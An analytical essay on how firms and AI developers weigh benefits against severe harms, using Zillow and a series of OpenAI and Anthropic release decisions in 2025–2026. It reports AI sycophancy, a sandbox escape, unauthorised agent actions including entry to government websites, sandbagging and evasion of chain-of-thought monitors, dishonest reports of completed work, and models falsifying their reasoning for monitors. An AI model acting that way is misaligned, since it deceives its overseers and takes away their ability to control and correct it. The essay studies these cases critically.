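Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to resell them at a small profit. To set its offers, it used algorithms to predict what each home would sell for a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. It closed the business that November, expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

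Managers decided how fast to buy, so the model was not solely to blame. But the case shows why testing a model on individual decisions can lead a company to underestimate its risk. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 homes at $350,000 each, and its forecasts are typically wrong by 10%, or $35,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by only about $3.5 million. If the model also overvalues every home by 5%, the firm loses $175 million. The firm would miss this risk if it based its business case on the typical error for one home, or if a committee reviewed a sample of purchases from a rising market.

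Zillow could still limit its loss by selling the homes and closing its home-buying business, and its shareholders and staff bore most of the harm. In these ways the business was more like a drug project than the release of a frontier model.

### One calculation or two

Companies seldom publish how their committees reach decisions, so the best evidence is in the methods they propose. Sidders estimates only the monetary benefit of AI, while FDA and VITAL rate only its potential harm. The cost of testing is the main link between the two, because it depends on the risk tier and can exceed the benefit. An agent that would save $300,000 isn't worth using if its risk tier calls for $500,000 of tests. Someone may also weigh benefit against harm informally when signing off, since the AstraZeneca site-selection agent needs approval from the business side before use.

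*Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a plan by You and colleagues for hospitals to introduce AI in four phases, as with a new drug. A hospital first runs the tool on old records or hides its output from staff, then tests it on live data with little effect on care, then compares it with usual practice, and finally monitors it in routine use. The hospital considers cost and return on investment in the early phases, so a tool can fail on either safety or value.

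Keeping the calculations apart stops a project leader from using a large saving to excuse a danger to patients, but it also means that nobody has to ask whether a risk is worth taking. VITAL has no score at which a company must refuse to use an agent, and a critical rating only requires more evidence and closer control.

The most severe harms discussed so far mostly don't arise from a single company's use of AI. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model would add more than 99% less cybercrime if only vetted customers could use it than if any paying customer could. A drug company that gives an agent to its own trial planners is close to the vetted case. The main exceptions are agents with enough access to damage other organisations' systems, and products that give the public access to a powerful model.

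Losses at many companies can also add up to a severe harm that no single company would notice. If 10,000 firms relied on the same model and a flaw in it cost each of them $10 million in the same week, the total would be $100 billion, which meets the expert panel's threshold for a catastrophe. A firm that put the chance of such a flaw at 1 in 100 would calculate an expected loss of $100,000, and would be right to deploy the tool if it saved more than that. Only the developer, or a regulator with access to its customer list, could see that the 10,000 losses would happen at the same time.

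## What AI developers did when release and safety conflicted

Companies that use AI can calculate the benefits and dangers separately, but a developer with a finished model has to weigh them together to decide whether to release it. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained several of these decisions.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

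OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, describes what the company knew at the time. Its usual tests looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It relied on the measurements and launched, then began withdrawing the update three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

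Part of the training had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs up. The A/B test also measured user approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on it.

Like a drug trial, an A/B test can also miss rare harms. If the update had led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, a test on 50,000 people would probably have found no such case, while a release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have produced about 5,000. OpenAI later promised to block launches over doubts like the testers', even when the numbers looked good.

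### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades, and it could exploit such flaws if a user asked. An early version also escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success, according to The Next Web. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, so that they could fix weaknesses before criminals had a comparable tool.

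Anthropic gave up public sales of its model for nine weeks, though the attention probably made up for some of the loss. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell can be good publicity, and RTÉ's *Fail Safe* considers this explanation but finds grounds for the caution. Some partners said the model was already finding more bugs than earlier tools had, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of large banks.

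On 9 June, eight days after filing confidential papers for its share sale, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It still considered Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, so the decision to release Fable depended on its safeguards working.

A day later, someone published a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, on X. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign-born employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic knew the most about the jailbreak but also had the strongest motive to play it down, so its review doesn't settle whether the government overreacted.

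Two weeks later, OpenAI staggered the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Customers needed US government clearance to use it, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

### Model 2 and Anthropic's August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The report also described Model 2, the stronger internal model that the company did not plan to sell, as noticeably better at many internal tasks.

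Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release and that Model 2 was one of them. There is no sign that the company gave up a planned launch, so the case is weak evidence that it held back a dangerous product.

Anthropic also kept the benefit of the model, as its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. The company said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. If an old model and a stronger new one both get full marks, the test can't show how much more dangerous the new one is. Anthropic therefore relied more on its own judgement in the setting where it thought a misalignment catastrophe was most likely.

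Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI was pausing some of its work, while Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that at the start of September Anthropic disclosed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The pause probably overlapped with the weeks in which Anthropic was saying it had no need to slow down.

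Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Such a condition is harder to evade than a fixed return date, although Anthropic itself decided when its teams had met it.

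### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The company was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face by another of its models.

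In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company feared severe harm if criminals used the model or if the model attacked systems without being asked. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard its framework sets for release. The framework leaves that decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but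 the announcement attributes it only to "we".

Astra went on sale on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so it had a lot to gain from releasing it. Its precautions delayed the release by about four weeks, required computing power to monitor the model's work, and might annoy customers if the monitors interrupted legitimate tasks.

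Two test results supported the decision:

- **Refusals:** In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, refused 59% of the time.
- **Traps:** OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident, with an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

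The refusal rate is less reassuring if attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99.5% for Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model, so the true figure may be much lower. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how often a determined attacker gets past all the safeguards together, which outsiders need to know.

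On release day, OpenAI disclosed a weakness that matters more for the trap tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage.

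OpenAI pointed out that it had told the model to hide in those tests, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol without that instruction. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The improvement may well be real, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding, and OpenAI released Astra knowing this.

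Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### The training pause and the model OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI already knew that its tests could miss important problems. In July, it had stopped its own staff from using a model built to work for long periods, after the model behaved in ways the tests had not caught. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company studied the failures, added new tests and then restored limited access. This was a small-scale staged release, and it worked as intended because a monitored trial among staff caught the fault.

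In late September, OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most advanced models. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

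During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

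This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a launch for safety. Sunk costs were high and the launch was weeks away, conditions in which the studies of drug companies suggest a firm would push on. The timing may have helped, because OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety, when a public show of restraint was more valuable than usual.

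OpenAI also lost less than the headlines suggested. By late October it had published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series, and its *Safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but not the way OpenAI made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car with brakes that sometimes fail, which nobody would think of selling. The comparison is fair in principle, but engineers can measure how often brakes fail, and Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

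### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three separate delays, which some news reports treated as one. The best known delays training of the next model by at least six weeks. According to a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it runs from November to January and applies to *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

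The other two delays concerned finished models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

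Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called the delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. That gives the announcement more weight, because researchers left idle by the delay could otherwise have sped up the next model in some other way.

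A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reasonably asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway, in which case it would give up little by delaying. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Neither had inside evidence, and the question can't be settled without Anthropic's training schedule.

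Anthropic's shares may have risen that morning for reasons other than the delay. Nolan notes weekend rumours that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is a modest step, half as long as the four weeks OpenAI took to decide that Astra was safe enough to sell.

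### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported employees' fears, drawing on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training of new models to stop.

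Researchers who understood the dangers also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common the fear is. But it fits what the companies and their staff have said publicly. OpenAI described Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

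OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic is right about internal models, and this is a reason against a remedy some people were discussing, which was to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. Anthropic's own staff were already using Model 2 internally.

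### Which view each decision resembles

Developers do not say that they follow one of the four views of severe harm, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Decision | Harm in question | What caution cost, or would have cost | What happened | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that encouraged anger or rash acts | A version that users preferred | Released, then withdrawn from the third day | Harm as a cost, but without an estimate |
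| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks by customers | Public sales of Anthropic's best model | About 50 partners had access; public release of the class after nine weeks | Limit |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The same, if safeguards failed | More weeks without public sales | Released; disabled three days later under a government order | Harm as a cost, then correction from outside |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Misaligned actions inside the company | Faster internal research | Used by staff but not sold | None clearly |
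| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyberattacks by users or by the model | OpenAI's most capable product | Released about four weeks after the warning | Limit, judged by the company |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Models acting outside their instructions | Delays to research | Two weeks, then eleven days | Limit |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions | An October launch | Scrapped | Limit |
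| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Theft of the model, poor alignment | At least six weeks of its lead | Due to last until January | Limit, with a call for outside rules |

In most of the 2026 decisions, companies appear to have applied limits. They said that a model had or hadn't met a standard, and did not say that the profit was too small to justify the risk. This may only reflect how they describe their decisions. A firm that privately weighs benefits against harms can still present the result as a standard, and if it sets the standard after seeing the model, outsiders can't tell which method it used.

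Astra is the best test because OpenAI had published the Critical threshold long before any model reached it. The threshold forced the company to stop some work and add safeguards, which a pure expected-value calculation would not automatically have required. But the word "sufficiently" leaves room for profit to influence the decision.

In none of these decisions did developers treat avoiding ruin as the first priority. Someone who did, and who shared Hubinger's estimate, would stop building more powerful models, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is far above any limit they could accept. Anthropic continues because it believes the danger would remain if it stopped on its own. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If there is an 80% chance that things go well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with a rival in the lead,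 then stopping unilaterally would double the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%.

The conclusion depends on the gap between those two figures. If a rival would be just as careful, Anthropic's presence adds nothing to safety and may do harm by speeding up the race. Every leading developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all continue. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, saying that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

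When AI developers call for regulation, they come closest to the view that a firm's own calculation leaves out most of the harm. Amodei wants binding rules, and Pachocki has proposed industry-wide limits on development. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

### Whether anyone published a probability

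None of the statements about these eight decisions gives a probability of severe harm or an estimate of expected harm. They give many other numbers, such as refusal rates, counts of flagged tasks and the share of computing power used for monitoring. These describe how a model behaved in tests, which is only one input to an estimate of expected harm.

Hubinger's probability is one person's estimate for AI as a whole over ten years, so it doesn't measure how much risk any one release adds. The 15–25% chance of doom that a commenter attributes to Amodei has the same limitation. Amodei also objects to treating the risk as fixed, which may explain why he prefers to list safeguards. But a company that thinks its safeguards change the odds could still publish its estimates with and without them.

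Outsiders can estimate how much a delay would have to reduce risk to justify the lost sales. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $0.8 billion in sales. For someone who counts harm as a cost, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic may think the delay does more than that, or it may never have made the calculation. The 10% is also a guess, so the result shows what the company would have to believe to justify the delay, not what it does believe.

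Without published risk estimates, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI demanded more evidence for Astra than for a less dangerous model, or whether Anthropic's "low" in August allowed more risk than its earlier "very low". Companies may have good reasons not to publish them, since an estimate would look more certain than it is and might turn up in a lawsuit.

### Whether limits held when delay was costly

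The record is mixed. Anthropic dropped its training pledge in February 2026, but two months later it withheld Mythos Preview even though none of its own rules required it to. OpenAI slowed down when Astra reached its threshold, but it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

Apart from the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, every restriction that has ended was short. The training pauses lasted from eleven days to several weeks, and the public waited nine weeks for a model of the Mythos class. Short delays may be all the problems required. OpenAI, for example, used its August pause to isolate test environments from the internet and extend its monitoring, and Astra then did better than its predecessor on most safety tests. The pauses show that developers will accept a few weeks' delay to work on a problem they know how to reduce, but not what a developer would do if it found a problem it couldn't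 fix.

Competition has not fully tested these limits either. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training during the summer of 2026, and OpenAI paused again in September, so neither could get far ahead of the other. A harder test would be for one developer to stop for six months while a rival kept going. Amodei has remarked that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the company that stopped would lose its lead.

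GPT-6.1 Astra is still the strongest evidence that a developer can keep to a safety limit. OpenAI had paid for the model and set a launch month, and it gave up the launch over faults that many customers might have tolerated. But those faults, dishonest reports and unauthorised actions, happen often enough for tests to detect. A model with a tiny chance of helping someone start an epidemic could pass the same tests.

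### What the record leaves out

Companies choose what to disclose. Anthropic did not reveal its summer pause until weeks after the incidents that led to it. If worried staff were overruled and nothing bad followed, the decision would seldom become public, because neither side would have much reason to publish it. The decision to release the GPT-4o update became public only because users noticed the fault within days.

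The record covers only two developers. According to Johnson, models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, but there is no comparable public account of either company delaying or scrapping a release as a result. They may have had fewer conflicts between release and safety, handled them more quietly, or yielded to safety concerns less often.

Results are a poor guide to whether any of these decisions was sound. The three uneventful months since Astra's release are almost no evidence of how much risk OpenAI accepted, and no one will learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done harm, because no one will use it.
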